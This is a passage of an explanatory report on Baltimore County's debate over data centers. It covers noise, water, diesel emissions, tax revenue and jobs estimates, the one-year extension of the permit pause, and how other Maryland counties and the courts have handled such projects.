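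A state water permit might not provide this protection, because data centers in the Potomac basin buy water from public suppliers and hold no withdrawal permits of their own, according to the Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin. If Woodlawn also bought public water, the county or the utility would have to set the limit.

Data centers that use less water still produce wastewater. Cooling water can contain chemicals that kill bacteria and slow corrosion, along with metals from the equipment. Klareich noted that even a closed loop eventually needs flushing, and asked how operators would dispose of the waste.

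### The hum and the generators

Data center noise comes mainly from cooling towers and fans, which are loud all the time, and diesel generators, which are loud only occasionally, according to the Fairfax County Environmental Quality Advisory Council's *Recommendations for the Siting of Data Centers* (2023). Saving water can increase fan noise, because cooling systems that don't evaporate water usually need more fans.

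Most people hear a 10-decibel increase as about a doubling in loudness, so a 105-decibel generator would sound about 32 times as loud as one at the draft's 55-decibel limit.

Neighbors of existing data centers complain most about the hum. It usually isn't loud enough to damage hearing but can disturb sleep and affect health, according to The Banner. Klareich told thejoyofptap that some people had moved their bedrooms to the basement to escape it. The hum doesn't get quieter at 2 in the morning, when a busy road usually does. Klareich also said that no long-term studies had followed children who go to school near data centers.

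Published measurements are scarce. During a visit to Loudoun County, someone in Klareich's group used a phone to measure 88 decibels at a data center's fence, across the street from houses. That is very loud for a residential street, but it was a single reading from an uncalibrated device. Klareich acknowledged that it included traffic noise, so it doesn't show how much of the noise came from the data center. Klareich also didn't give the center's size.

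Noise rules generally use A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low sounds because human ears are less sensitive to them. This weighting lowers the reading for a 100-hertz hum by about 19 decibels. In testimony to Montgomery County, Amos (2026) argued that A-weighted readings do not adequately capture the constant low rumble that people near data centers describe. A data center could meet a 55-decibel limit and still keep someone awake. Baltimore County could address this by setting a separate limit for low-frequency noise.

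### Would 750 feet be enough?

Outdoors, sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance from it doubles. To apply that rule to the draft's figure of 105 decibels for a generator, the county would need to know how far from the generator the sound was measured. WMAR-2 News does not give the distance.

Manufacturers often rate a generator's noise at 23 feet, or seven meters. If the 105-decibel figure was measured there, and the level drops six decibels each time the distance doubles, a house 750 feet away would get about 75 decibels. That is 20 above the 55-decibel limit, or 100 times the sound energy the limit allows.

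Other starting distances change the answer a lot, but none of the likely ones meets the limit:

| Distance at which the generator produces 105 decibels | One generator, heard at 750 feet | Twelve generators, heard at 750 feet | Distance needed for one to reach 55 decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 feet | 57 decibels | 68 decibels | About 950 feet |
| 23 feet | 75 decibels | 86 decibels | About 1.4 miles |
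| 50 feet | 81 decibels | 92 decibels | About 3 miles |

The setback would be enough by itself only if the 105 decibels were measured less than two and a half feet from the generator. The table doesn't account for air, trees and buildings, which absorb or block some sound, especially over longer distances. But The Banner reports that each data center building can have a dozen or more generators, and twelve running together are about 11 decibels louder than one.

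Lengthening setbacks to the minimum Klareich recommends, 1,500 to 2,000 feet from schools and other sensitive places, would reduce noise by only another 6 to 9 decibels.

A heavily insulated enclosure with a good exhaust silencer can cut a generator's noise much more, by roughly 30 decibels. In the 23-foot example, one generator would then produce about 45 decibels at 750 feet, well under the limit, and twelve would produce about 56, just over it. But if the draft's 105 decibels already included an enclosure, the county couldn't count the reduction again.

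Fairfax County requires data centers to enclose their generators and cooling equipment in a building, except in three of its industrial districts. Baltimore County's draft would steer data centers toward industrial land, so if the county copied that rule, it would have to drop the exception for industrial sites near homes.

The calculation is less reliable for fans because a roof covered with them is a wide source, and its sound fades more slowly at first. Using the same simple rule, all the cooling equipment together could produce about 72 decibels at 100 feet and still meet the limit at 750 feet. Whether a 150-megawatt center could stay within that level would depend on its equipment, which nobody has chosen for Woodlawn.

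Draft recommendations from Montgomery County describe a better way to check noise, and Fairfax County already requires it. The developer measures the existing noise, models the noise the data center would add, and tests the equipment once it is running. The test matters most because modeling can't detect a badly installed fan.

A developer could fairly reply that generators rarely run and that modern equipment can be much quieter than the draft's worst figure. Both arguments are weaker for the hum than for generators, because the hum is there every night.

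### What diesel generators emit

Diesel backup generators keep the servers on when the grid fails. They release nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone on hot days, and fine particles, which can travel deep into the lungs. A 150-megawatt center would need about 50 generators, plus spares, if each supplied 3 megawatts.

Operators also run the generators for tests. A commenter on an Amazon project in Frederick County expected each generator to run for five to 10 minutes a week, with other tests less often, according to a Maryland Department of the Environment response document (2026). The weekly tests would total four to nine hours a year per generator. But if an operator tested 50 generators one at a time, a neighbor could hear generators for four to eight hours every week. Klareich told thejoyofptap that diesel engines pollute most at startup and while idling, so short tests may pollute more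 than their length suggests.

How much a generator pollutes depends heavily on its type of engine. Federal rules let emergency generators meet an older standard, Tier 2, which for large engines allows 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel vapors combined per kilowatt-hour. The stricter Tier 4 standard allows 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides. A 150-megawatt center running on generators at full load for a day could emit about 23 metric tons of nitrogen oxides and fuel vapors under the Tier 2 limit, or about 2.4 metric tons of nitrogen oxides under the Tier 4 limit. Amos called Tier 4 "a good start" and wanted Montgomery County to ask how operators would use the generators. Klareich suggested batteries for perhaps half the backup power.

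Few measurements exist of the air people breathe near data centers. According to The Banner, researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University found that data center generators did not run often, but that some facilities already released 30 percent or more of the pollution their permits allowed. The findings help in checking permits, which often assume generators run far more hours than they do, but they don't show how much pollution reached nearby homes. The Banner doesn't give the size of the facilities.

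*Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility* (Cork and Dominici, 2026) estimates the health effects of fine particles from the on-site power system that the state had permitted at a Virginia data center. Cork and Dominici prepared the report for the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group. The estimates are forecasts and would apply to Woodlawn only if the generators there ran for similar hours and burned similar fuel.

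The Maryland General Assembly told the state environment department to evaluate the data center industry's potential effects on air and water quality, but the final report was not due until September 1, 2026, more than six weeks after county staff presented their draft.

### What state permits control

A data center's generators need a state air permit. The Maryland Department of the Environment says these permits strictly control how long and at what capacity generators can run, and that each permit requires a local meeting and a comment period. The permits are the industry's best answer to concerns about air pollution, because the limits are public and the state can enforce them.

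The state can approve a permit despite objections raised during the comment period. On March 25, 2026, it approved Amazon's emergency generators for a new campus in Frederick, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Maryland Department of Environment Approves Air Permit for Frederick Data Center* (2026). Residents had raised concerns about cumulative pollution, the testing schedule and the site's distance from Carroll Manor Elementary School. The department said it had heard these concerns and was confident that the permit protected public health.

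Some projects may also need a certificate of public convenience and necessity from the Public Service Commission, according to Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026). The commission once had more power to stop a project. It rejected Aligned Data Centers' request to install 168 generators in Frederick County, and in 2024 the company said it was abandoning its campus there. The project resumed after state legislators changed the law that year to make it easier for data centers to use backup generators, The Banner reports.

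An air permit also may not address the most important issue in Woodlawn, where a data center would add to existing pollution from traffic and other sources. The county could ask for Tier 4 engines and ban routine tests on days with high ozone. Klareich wants counties to start monitoring the air before anyone builds, so they can later tell what a data center added. With the Woodlawn project on hold, Baltimore County has time to collect a full year of readings.

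## What jobs and tax revenue are at stake?

A 150-megawatt data center in Woodlawn could pay Baltimore County very roughly $16 million to $44 million a year in taxes, but it would probably employ fewer than 100 people once it opened. Supporters therefore have a strong case on revenue, while their argument about jobs depends mostly on construction work.

### The supporters' case

A data center holds a lot of expensive equipment that the county can tax, and its small staff adds few children to the county's schools and few cars to its roads. The Maryland Tech Council, building trades unions and developers make this argument most often. Griffin Benton of the Maryland Building Industry Association told The BayNet that data centers were one way for counties to "get a quick shot of revenue." A few residents made a more cautious version of this argument to the Planning Board in May.

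*Potential Impact of Large Data Center Development in Maryland*, a 2020 Mangum Economics study posted by the tech trade group NetChoice, estimates that a 20-megawatt data center with 25 employees would pay Baltimore County $5.6 million a year. Schooling the employees' children and providing other services to their households would cost about $171,000, so the county would collect about $33 for every dollar it spent.

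That cost estimate is too low because it leaves out contractors and any county spending on the site, such as enforcing noise rules. Even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, the county would still take in far more than it spent.

Supporters can also point to the office complex in Woodlawn, which lost its tenant in 2023. Demand for offices that size may never return, and a data center would put the land back to use with a tiny fraction of the old commuter traffic.

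### How the county would tax a data center

A data center in Baltimore County would owe three main local taxes, at rates that Mangum Economics listed in 2020:

- **Real property tax**, on the land and building, at $1.10 per $100 of assessed value.
- **Personal property tax**, on servers and other equipment, at $2.75 per $100.
- **Energy tax**, on electricity, at about half a cent per kilowatt-hour.

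The equipment rate is higher than in some Maryland counties but well below Loudoun County's. MuniCap's *Quantum Frederick Data Center* (2023), a presentation to Frederick County, listed rates of $1.74 in Montgomery County, $2.17 in Washington County and $4.20 in Loudoun.

Prince William County, Virginia, raised its tax rate on computer equipment from $3.70 to $4.15, according to its *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). Baltimore County can't easily do the same because Maryland law caps a county's equipment rate at 2.5 times its real property rate, and Baltimore County's $2.75 rate is already at the cap. To go higher, the county would have to raise the real property rate, which homeowners also pay.

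Equipment also loses taxable value quickly. Maryland generally reduces the taxable value of computer equipment by 30 percent of its original cost each year, to a minimum of 10 percent. On $100 million of servers, the county would collect about $1.9 million in the first year, $1.1 million in the second and $275,000 in the third. The county can sustain that revenue only if the operator keeps buying new servers. Most large operators do, but part of the county's budget would depend on a company's purchasing plans.

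State law also allows counties to reduce or eliminate the equipment tax on data centers. Anne Arundel County has offered tax breaks since 2022 to centers that invest $10 million and create at least 10 jobs, according to WMAR's *Mapping the data center rush*. Baltimore County's draft would deny data centers county incentives, which should protect most of the revenue if the council follows the draft.

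The biggest tax break is a 2020 state law that exempts qualified data centers from sales tax on their equipment. At Maryland's 6 percent rate, an operator buying $1 billion of servers saves $60 million. The county doesn't receive sales tax, so the exemption reduces state revenue but doesn't affect the county's property tax revenue.

Mangum Economics argued that such exemptions pay for themselves, because data centers would otherwise go to one of the many other states that offer them. Its evidence was that Virginia gained $1.09 in state tax in 2017 for every dollar it exempted. That is barely above breaking even, and Virginia would have lost money if even a modest share of those data centers would have come without the exemption.

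Maryland's exemption may not last. A repeal bill never left committee, according to the Maryland Tech Council, which said repeal would have made the state less competitive. But Ramirez (2026), in *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development*, reported on September 23 that Governor Moore planned to work with legislators to repeal the exemption. Willis and Wintrode (2026), in *Moore wanted to ‘supercharge’ Maryland data centers. Now he’s changing course*, describe Moore as under pressure from both the industry, which has labor support, and groups that want more regulation. Repeal would not directly bring Baltimore County any money, and it could make it harder to find an operator for Woodlawn.

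### The $20 million estimate

Supporters most often cite an estimate that a data center would bring Prince George's County $19.9 million a year. It comes from *Economic & Fiscal Impacts of Data Center Development in Prince George’s County* (2025), a study by the Baltimore consulting firm Sage Policy Group. The Maryland Tech Council commissioned the study with three construction union locals, which represent electricians, steamfitters and plumbers, according to the council's *New Study*. WTOP's *What’s at stake as Prince George’s County ponders data centers?* (2025) notes that the unions all stand to benefit from construction. Sage's chief executive, Anirban Basu, also chairs Baltimore County's Economic Advisory Committee.

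The study models a hypothetical data center of 800,000 square feet and 300 megawatts. Sage assumed that the building would cost $720 million, excluding equipment, and that the county would assess the finished property at $800 million. At that value, the county would collect $8 million a year in real property tax. Tax on the equipment would add $11.8 million, and income tax from the workers would add only about $100,000.

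The BayNet described this as the revenue from a center "like the one proposed in Landover." The Landover plan is for 4.1 million square feet, according to The Banner, about five times the size of Sage's model. If revenue rose in proportion to floor space, the full Landover project would pay about $100 million a year.

Sage's total could be too high because it doesn't account for a possible county tax credit on equipment. It could also be too low because it leaves out the county's energy tax, which Mangum Economics listed in 2020 at just under one cent per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 300-megawatt center with an 80 percent load factor would owe about $20 million a year in energy tax, which would double the estimate.

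A second study by the same firm shows how much the assumptions matter. Sage Policy Group's *Economic & Fiscal Impact of a Data Center Development in Calvert County* (2026) forecast $44.6 million a year from a building only 10 percent larger. Sage used the developer's construction estimate of $1,700 per square foot instead of $900 and expected far more revenue from equipment. Neither amount is guaranteed. In the summer of 2026, Amazon scrapped a data center project in Calvert County, The Banner reported.

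| Study | Size | County revenue per year | Permanent jobs at the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mangum, Baltimore County | 165,000 square feet, 20 MW | $5.6 million | 25 |
| Sage, Prince George's County | 800,000 square feet, 300 MW | $19.9 million | 100 |
| Sage, Calvert County | 880,000 square feet | $44.6 million | 110 |

### What Howard County collects

Howard County, just southwest of Baltimore County, collected $552,176 from its data centers in tax year 2025, according to Howard County Council's *Council Bill 31-2026 Fiscal Analysis* (2026). The total was $507,619 two years earlier. Opponents could fairly say that Howard County has actually collected this money, while the $20 million is a forecast that the industry paid for.

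The two figures still can't be compared, because they describe very different buildings. Sage modeled a new 300-megawatt center full of recently bought servers. Howard's analysis lists only one address, on Eternal Rings Drive in Laurel, and does not give the site's power capacity or the value of its equipment. The Banner lists two other centers in Howard County, one of which belongs to the University of Maryland Medical System, a nonprofit that probably owes little or no property tax. Howard also gives data centers a tax credit, which its council has asked a task force to consider removing.

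Frederick County would be a much better test, because the tax bills for its finished hyperscale data center buildings would show the actual tax on a new one.

### What Woodlawn might pay

Nobody has published a revenue estimate for the Woodlawn project, and nobody could make a very good one without an operator. But the other studies provide a basis for a range. The lower estimate below takes half of the property and equipment values in Sage's Prince George's study, because Woodlawn would use half as many megawatts. The higher one multiplies Mangum's values by 7.5. Both use Baltimore County's 2020 tax rates and assume the center would run at 80 percent of its maximum load.

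| Tax | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | $400 million at $1.10 per $100: $4.4 million | $1.61 billion at $1.10 per $100: $17.7 million |
| Equipment, after depreciation | $236 million at $2.75 per $100: $6.5 million | $750 million at $2.75 per $100: $20.6 million |
| Electricity | 1.05 billion kWh at $0.0053: $5.6 million | 1.05 billion kWh at $0.0053: $5.6 million |
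| **Total per year** | **$16.5 million** | **$43.9 million** |

The higher estimate is probably more accurate for a full data center. Mangum assumed that construction would cost almost $11 million per megawatt, while Sage assumed $2.4 million, which is very little for a building with modern power and cooling systems. A center full of the newest AI chips could owe even more tax, while an empty one would owe little beyond the tax on its land and building.

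The county's general fund, which pays for most schools, police and other local services, is roughly $2.8 billion a year. The Woodlawn project would add 0.6 to 1.6 percent to it, or $50 to $140 a year per household. Data centers across the region may already be adding about $120 a year to each household's electricity costs. Residents who expect to bear those costs anyway have a good reason to want the revenue.

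The net gain would be smaller because the county already collects some property tax on the vacant offices, and Maryland gives less school aid to counties with larger tax bases. The county also wouldn't collect most of the new revenue until after construction.

The council asked the Planning Board to study tax revenue and economic benefits, but press accounts of the July draft give no revenue estimate. If the draft also lacks one, that is a serious gap, because council members can't sensibly decide how strict a setback should be without knowing roughly what the projects it would block would have paid in taxes.

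The Maryland General Assembly told the University of Maryland's business school to study how data centers would affect state and local revenue. The findings would be more credible than estimates from the industry's consultants, but they were still not readily available by early December.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Sage estimated that building its Prince George's center would provide 3,365 construction jobs, with pay and benefits averaging about $72,000. The study counts each year of work as one job, so an electrician who works on the site for two years counts as two jobs. The estimate works out to 4.7 years of work for every $1 million spent on the building.

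A project half that size in Woodlawn would employ an average of about 840 people over two years, close to the "loose guess" of 1,000 that union leader Mike McHale gave residents in December 2025. The work pays well, which explains the unions' support, but many of the workers would commute from elsewhere. Sage assumed that county residents would hold only about a third of the jobs in Prince George's.

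Permanent jobs are much scarcer. Data centers typically need 20 to 30 permanent staff per 100 megawatts, according to *Research examines data center job creation* (2026) on Conduit Street, the Maryland Association of Counties' blog. At that rate, Woodlawn would have about 30 to 45. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot center has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. At that rate, a 400,000-square-foot building in Woodlawn would have about 80.

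Conduit Street, citing the Brookings Institution, reports that a study of 770 data centers in 93 counties found that they often created significantly fewer permanent jobs than their backers had projected. In August 2025, the Maryland Tech Council's *Data Centers Can Accelerate Maryland’s Job Growth and Bridge State’s Budget Gap* projected nearly 500 permanent jobs from an 800,000-square-foot center. Three months later, a study the council commissioned for Prince George's County estimated 309 for a center of the same size, with only 100 at the center itself and the rest at suppliers, restaurants and other businesses.

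Virginia's data center industry added 1,610 jobs in fiscal year 2025 and received about $1.9 billion in tax incentives, Conduit Street reports. That is almost $1.2 million per added job. This figure overstates the cost because the incentives also went to centers that had opened in earlier years, but they would still be an expensive way to create jobs after any reasonable adjustment.

Other uses of the same land would employ more people. A warehouse covering 35 percent of the 42 acres in Woodlawn, with one worker for every 2,000 square feet, would employ about 320 people. If the county assessed it at $150 per square foot, its owner would pay about $1.1 million a year in real property tax.

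| Use of the 42 acres | Workers per acre | County tax per year |
|---|---|---|
| Former Social Security offices, when full | About 240 | Not estimated |
| Warehouse | About 8 | About $1 million |
| 150-megawatt data center | 1 to 2 | $16 million to $44 million |

The warehouse would employ several times as many people as the data center, but the data center would pay about 15 times as much tax, even by the lower estimate. The county could spend that money on anything, including schools and job training in Woodlawn. The Prince George's County Data Center Task Force's *Qualified Data Centers in Prince George's County* (2025) concluded that the economic and community benefits of data centers outweighed the harm, though it acknowledged that direct jobs could be limited. The task force included developers and union representatives as well as community groups. According to the report, Loudoun County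 puts more than $100 million a year from data center taxes into schools and services.

Woodlawn has no guarantee of a similar return. Property taxes go into the county's general budget, and the draft asked the county only to explore contracts that would direct money to the neighborhoods around a site. Without such a contract, Woodlawn would compete with the rest of the county for revenue from the nearby data center.

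## How did county officials respond after the hearing?

On September 22, 2026, nineteen days after the hearing, the County Council extended the pause on data center permits by a year. It did not adopt the draft rules, and it appears to have passed no other data center law by early December. That leaves the decision to a larger council and a new county executive, Julian Jones.

The hearing probably did not cause the extension. David Marks had announced in July that he planned to seek a longer pause, and the proposal for a one-year extension was public the day before residents testified. Several council members already wanted to extend the pause, and the crowd in Towson gave the council another reason to do so.

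### The Planning Board's vote

The Planning Board had scheduled its vote on the report for September 17. It is unclear whether the board approved the report that day, whether it changed the draft in response to testimony, or whether the report reached the council by the October 1 deadline. The board could have postponed the vote to its next regular meeting, on October 1, and still met the deadline.

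Any changes to the draft would matter more than the date. If the board forwarded the July version unchanged, the new council will have to settle questions that version leaves open, such as where to measure the setback and whether small centers face the same rules as large ones.

### What Bill 79-26 does

The extension is Bill 79-26, which the Baltimore County Council lists as "Data Centers – Extension of Temporary Controls Enacted Under Bill 3-26." The title suggests that the council kept the February restrictions and mainly changed how long they last. If so, county agencies still cannot accept or approve development plans, zoning petitions or permits for data centers.

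Bansil reported that the council passed the bill on a Tuesday night. CBS News' *Baltimore County to vote on extending data center moratorium until December 2027* (2026) had reported that the vote was expected on Monday. At the same meeting, the council also voted on housing, trash, the inspector general's office and the proposed Lutherville Station development, according to *Baltimore County extends data center pause, advances Lutherville Station, renter protections* (Doyle, 2026).

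CBS News reported that the proposed pause would run through the end of 2027. That fits a one-year extension, since the old pause had to end by January 1, 2027.

The old pause could also end early, 90 days after the board submitted its report. The council almost certainly removed or replaced that clause, because otherwise the extension could have left the length of the pause unchanged.

How each member voted is also unclear. In July, council chair Mike Ertel told The Banner, "I don't know who would necessarily be against it," and said every member had concerns about data centers. By then, only Marks and Ertel had publicly backed an extension. Three of the seven members did not respond to The Banner's questions.

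It is also unclear whether the council exempted anyone. The title mentions no exemption, and the February pause seems to have had no size threshold. Without an exemption, the small data centers in Nottingham and Owings Mills would probably have to wait until 2028 for permission to expand.

### Why the council wanted another year

Marks first proposed six months, arguing that a lame-duck council should not rush. By September the proposal was for a year. Marks praised the board's work but told WMAR-2 News, "we're simply rushing it if we try to quickly enact their recommendations." Marks also wanted more time for public comment.

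The calendar supports Marks's position. Without an extension, a report delivered on October 1 would have left the council until December 30 to replace the 2024 law. New members take office in December, and even Bill 3-26, a simple pause, took four weeks to pass after it was introduced. The new council could hardly have written and passed a full set of zoning rules in less than four weeks. Either the outgoing council would have had to write them, or data centers would have been legal by right again.

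The case for extending by a year rather than six months is weaker but still reasonable. A six-month extension would have ended around July 1, 2027, so the new members would have been writing data center rules while working on their first county budget. A year also lets them see what the state legislature does in its 2027 session, when Governor Moore plans to seek repeal of the sales tax exemption for data center equipment.

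Waiting also had a political advantage. The Banner noted in July that a longer pause would ease the pressure on members to act before the November election. Marks and Ertel were running for reelection, and Jones was running for county executive. A vote to wait offended only the industry, whereas a vote on a setback would have disappointed either the building trades or the residents who wanted a ban.

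Howard County's council had a stronger reason to wait. It could not change its zoning code until after the election, according to The Banner, and its pause was partly meant to give the incoming council time. Baltimore County's council was apparently free to change its zoning rules. It adopted several zoning bills numbered just after the data center extension, including new rules for schools, beauty services and shops.

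The delay also means that many of the people writing the rules in 2027 will be new to the subject, a drawback Marks leaves out of his argument. The outgoing council had spent most of a year learning about an industry it had misjudged. Two of its members, Pat Young, who wrote the original pause, and Izzy Patoka, who cast the only vote against the 2024 law, gave up their seats to run for county executive.

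### The industry's objection

Kelly Schulz of the Maryland Tech Council had called the longer pause premature without the board's report. She also thought the County Council should answer residents' questions without an extension, or risk missing opportunities for growth.

The council had ordered the study to help it make a decision, but before the study formally arrived, some members proposed delaying that decision. If the study had turned out thorough and uncontroversial, members might have acted on it to meet the old deadline.

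To decide whether to extend the pause, council members needed to know only whether the report's recommendations could become law by the end of December, not what they were. The council can end a pause early by passing new rules, but it might not be able to revoke an approval once a developer has started building. How much the extra year affects the industry depends on whether a company was ready to build. Security Land, which owns the Woodlawn site, is the only landowner known to have been waiting, and it had not announced an operator.

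### What the election changed

Julian Jones won the race for county executive on November 3 (Kobell, 2026, *Julian Jones set to become the first elected Black Baltimore County executive*). His record on data centers is mixed, as he voted for both the 2024 law and the February pause. In July, he declined to comment on extending the pause.

Despite that silence, the executive has several ways to influence the outcome. Jones will run the departments that review building plans, appoint eight members of the Planning Board as their terms end, and have the power to veto the council's bills. Elsewhere in Maryland, county executives have sometimes acted before their councils. Harford County's executive asked for the ban there, and Montgomery County's imposed a pause by executive order.

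The new council has nine seats, so five votes make a majority. On election night, *A bigger, younger, more diverse Baltimore County Council takes shape* (Bensimon, 2026) described the incoming members as more racially and ideologically diverse than the old council. This diversity makes their votes on data centers harder to predict.

Shawn McIntosh, the Democrat who had called for a ban in July, made the clearest promise. McIntosh beat the Republican incumbent, Nino Mangione, in a northern district, and another Democrat, Arkia Wade, flipped a second Republican seat. Bansil (2026) called both districts conservative strongholds in *MAGA candidates Mangione and Fazenbaker lose as Democrats reshape Baltimore County Council*.

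McIntosh's win suggests that a candidate can call for a ban on data centers and still win in a conservative district. It doesn't show that voters wanted a ban, since they had many other reasons to choose between the two candidates, and Mangione had been on the council only since June. Opposition to data centers had already crossed party lines in Harford County, where the executive is a Republican.

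McIntosh will also represent an area with little to lose from a ban. The 2024 law did not allow data centers in most of the north, and the draft would keep them out of any part beyond the Urban-Rural Demarcation Line. The vote would most affect the districts of members from the southeast and southwest, including whoever represents Woodlawn.

The other Democratic candidates promised less. In July, seven of the nine said they supported a one-year extension and would pursue one if elected. The outgoing council passed the extension six weeks before the election, so those who won will take office with that promise already met and no commitment to a setback, a size limit or a ban.

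Nobody appears to have introduced a new data center bill since. As of October 21, the council's legislation list had nothing on the subject after Bill 79-26. The outgoing members had just voted to leave the matter to their successors, so they had little reason to introduce a bill in their last weeks.

### What other Maryland governments chose

By August, 13 of Maryland's 23 counties had enacted temporary pauses, News From The States reported. A bill for a statewide pause had stalled in a House of Delegates committee in February, according to S&P Global, so each county set its own length and exemptions. Dates marked "about" below are estimated as if each pause began when the local council passed it.

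| Place | Measure | End date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harford County | Ban | None | Data centers of any size |
| Prince George's County | Two-year pause | About July 2028 | Hyperscale centers |
| Montgomery County | 18-month pause | About January 2028 | Centers of 25 MW or more that lack building permits |
| Baltimore County | Pause, extended by a year | End of 2027 | Data centers of any size, as far as is known |
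| Anne Arundel County | 15-month pause | About December 2027 | New centers, but not expansions of existing ones |
| Howard County | Pause | November 2, 2027 | New centers |
| Baltimore City | One-year pause | About May 2027 | Centers of 10 MW or more |

In September, **Harford County** was still the only county in Maryland with a permanent ban on data centers, according to *How 2 political outsiders led the push* (Bansil, 2026). The campaign there, much like Woodlawn's, began with one proposed site. The owner of a golf course wanted to build a hyperscale campus on it, and two neighbors, Bryan Cornell and Krissy Flatau, organized against the plan. Flatau told News From The States that her children and grandchildren might never want to visit a home across the street from an industrial site.

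Prince George's County is the best example of why to be cautious about pauses. A county task force finished its study of data centers in November 2025, but the council did not act on the recommendations, The Banner reported. In July 2026 the council instead approved a two-year pause. Alexander Austin, head of the county's Chamber of Commerce, told members that they had "spent an enormous amount of time studying the issue" and that two years was too long, according to The Banner. The council's chair, Krystal Oriadha, had wanted a full ban and called the pause a compromise, Spotlight PA (2026) reported.

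The pause in Prince George's County did not end the argument over zoning. A later proposal would have allowed data centers in two more zones, and opponents objected that the county still lacked adequate rules for them. Baltimore County could be in the same position in late 2027, with a finished report, a pause about to expire and no replacement for its 2024 law.

In **Montgomery County**, the county executive ordered a six-month pause in June. In a July memo, council members said the pause should also be in legislation and that developers and residents needed "some measure of regulatory certainty" while the county worked out permanent rules (Montgomery County Council, 2026). One member wanted two years and another wanted six months. They compromised on 18 months, The Banner reported.

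Montgomery's pause stopped a project that was already well advanced. The developer Atmosphere had been planning a data center campus in Dickerson. Its chief executive, Chuck McBride, said he was disappointed after working with the council on what he called a "unique redevelopment opportunity." Security Land could make a similar claim about an empty office complex, but it had done far less work.

Anne Arundel County unanimously passed its 15-month pause on September 21, the night before Baltimore County's vote. Gellman (2026) reported in *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban* that the pause exempts expansions at existing sites, such as the 109,455-square-foot Sandy Farms center in Severn. The exemption lets a company that has already invested in the county keep growing, but it gives residents near an existing center less protection than people who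 live near an empty lot.

Anne Arundel County worked on its zoning during the pause. Anne Arundel County Council's *Bill No. 63-26* (2026) would change the definition of a data storage center and "grandfather" certain centers, letting them continue under earlier rules. The council held a hearing on an amended version on October 5. Baltimore County could take the same approach and pass the less disputed parts of its draft, such as the end of by-right approval, months before it settles on a setback.

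Baltimore City set the lowest size threshold in the table. Its council passed the pause in May, along with a nine-month study of the effects on the power system, household bills, the economy and health, Baltimore Fishbowl (2026) reported. Opilo (2026) reported in *What we learned this week about Baltimore's plans for data centers* that the city was weighing new regulations by late September. If the study takes the full nine months, the city would have about three months to turn the findings into law.

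The city and Montgomery County both set a size threshold, which Baltimore County's 2024 law lacks. The 150-megawatt Woodlawn project would be far over either threshold, while the Social Security Administration's old 5-megawatt center there would have been under both. A 25-megawatt threshold would also have the advantage of matching the one in Maryland's new electricity tariff for very large customers, so a developer could not easily describe the same project as large to the utility and small to the county.

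Four large suburban counties now have pauses that end between November 2027 and January 2028. Developers who have been waiting could then compare four new sets of rules at once. If Baltimore County's rules were much looser than its neighbors', it could attract more projects than its new council expects. The councils could reduce that risk by sharing drafts during 2027.

### A ban, a pause or strict zoning

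A permanent ban would give Woodlawn residents the most definite answer. It would replace the by-right permission in the 2024 law, and nobody would have to argue about noise levels or hire an expert to testify before an administrative law judge. The county would give up the tax revenue, which could be very roughly $16 million to $44 million a year for a project like Woodlawn's. A later council could also repeal the ban with an ordinary bill.

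The county would have to write a ban carefully because the 2024 law's definition of a data center is broad enough that it could include a hospital's server building. A ban using that definition might stop projects that nobody at the hearing had complained about. Existing centers could normally stay open as "nonconforming uses" (uses that were legal when they began), but they could have trouble expanding. A size threshold or an exemption like Anne Arundel's would avoid most of these problems.

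A pause is less politically risky for the council and easier to undo. It has worked so far, in that no hyperscale center is under construction in the county. But it does not improve the underlying law, and it becomes harder to defend over time. Needing more time to study is a good reason to wait in 2026, but if the council still gave that reason in 2028, long after the Planning Board had finished its work, it would appear to want a ban without having to vote for one.

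Of the county's choices, only strict zoning could let it collect revenue from a large data center while protecting the people nearby, but it is also the hardest to get right. If the council wrote a weak noise rule or forgot to say where to measure the setback, residents might not discover the mistake until a center was running. But a setback long enough to disqualify every available site would amount to a ban, and landowners would learn this only after paying for surveys and lawyers.

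The council could combine these choices by keeping the pause through 2027, banning centers above a certain size, and using the draft's rules for smaller ones. That would answer the objection to hyperscale centers while still allowing small businesses to have server buildings. It would not satisfy the Maryland Tech Council or, judging by McIntosh's July statement, McIntosh.

### Legal challenges

Maryland counties are in a fairly strong position to defend a pause on data centers. They have home rule, which means state law gives them broad authority over local matters, according to the law firm Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which local governments have only the powers the state has granted them. A developer suing a county would therefore have a harder time in Maryland than in Virginia arguing that the county had no power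 to impose a pause.

Security Land would also struggle to show that it already had a legal right to build. In Maryland, a landowner generally gains that right only after obtaining a valid permit and starting visible construction under it. The company had applied for demolition permits, but nobody had applied to build a data center in the county when the February pause began.

A landowner could also claim that the pause "takes" its property, which would require the county to pay compensation. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, though it suggested that courts might be especially skeptical of pauses longer than a year. Baltimore County's pause will have lasted almost two years by the end of 2027. The claim looks weak because that is well short of 32 months and Security Land can still use its land for something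 other than a data center. Another long extension would make the claim stronger.

Courts usually uphold a zoning law if the council had a reasonable basis for it. The noise, water use and power demand of hyperscale campuses would probably be enough to justify banning them, but they are less convincing reasons to ban a small building full of servers. In neighboring Pennsylvania, courts generally require each municipality to allow every lawful land use somewhere within its borders. Maryland does not appear to have such a rule, so a countywide ban is legally safer in Baltimore County than it would be in Pennsylvania.

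Strict zoning would be less vulnerable to a single lawsuit that could overturn everything, but it could lead to many smaller lawsuits. Each developer that lost before an administrative law judge could appeal, and so could neighbors when a developer won. The county would do better in those cases if it could cite evidence for its numbers. A 750-foot setback, for example, is easier to defend if the Planning Board's final report explains why it is not 500 or 1,000 feet.
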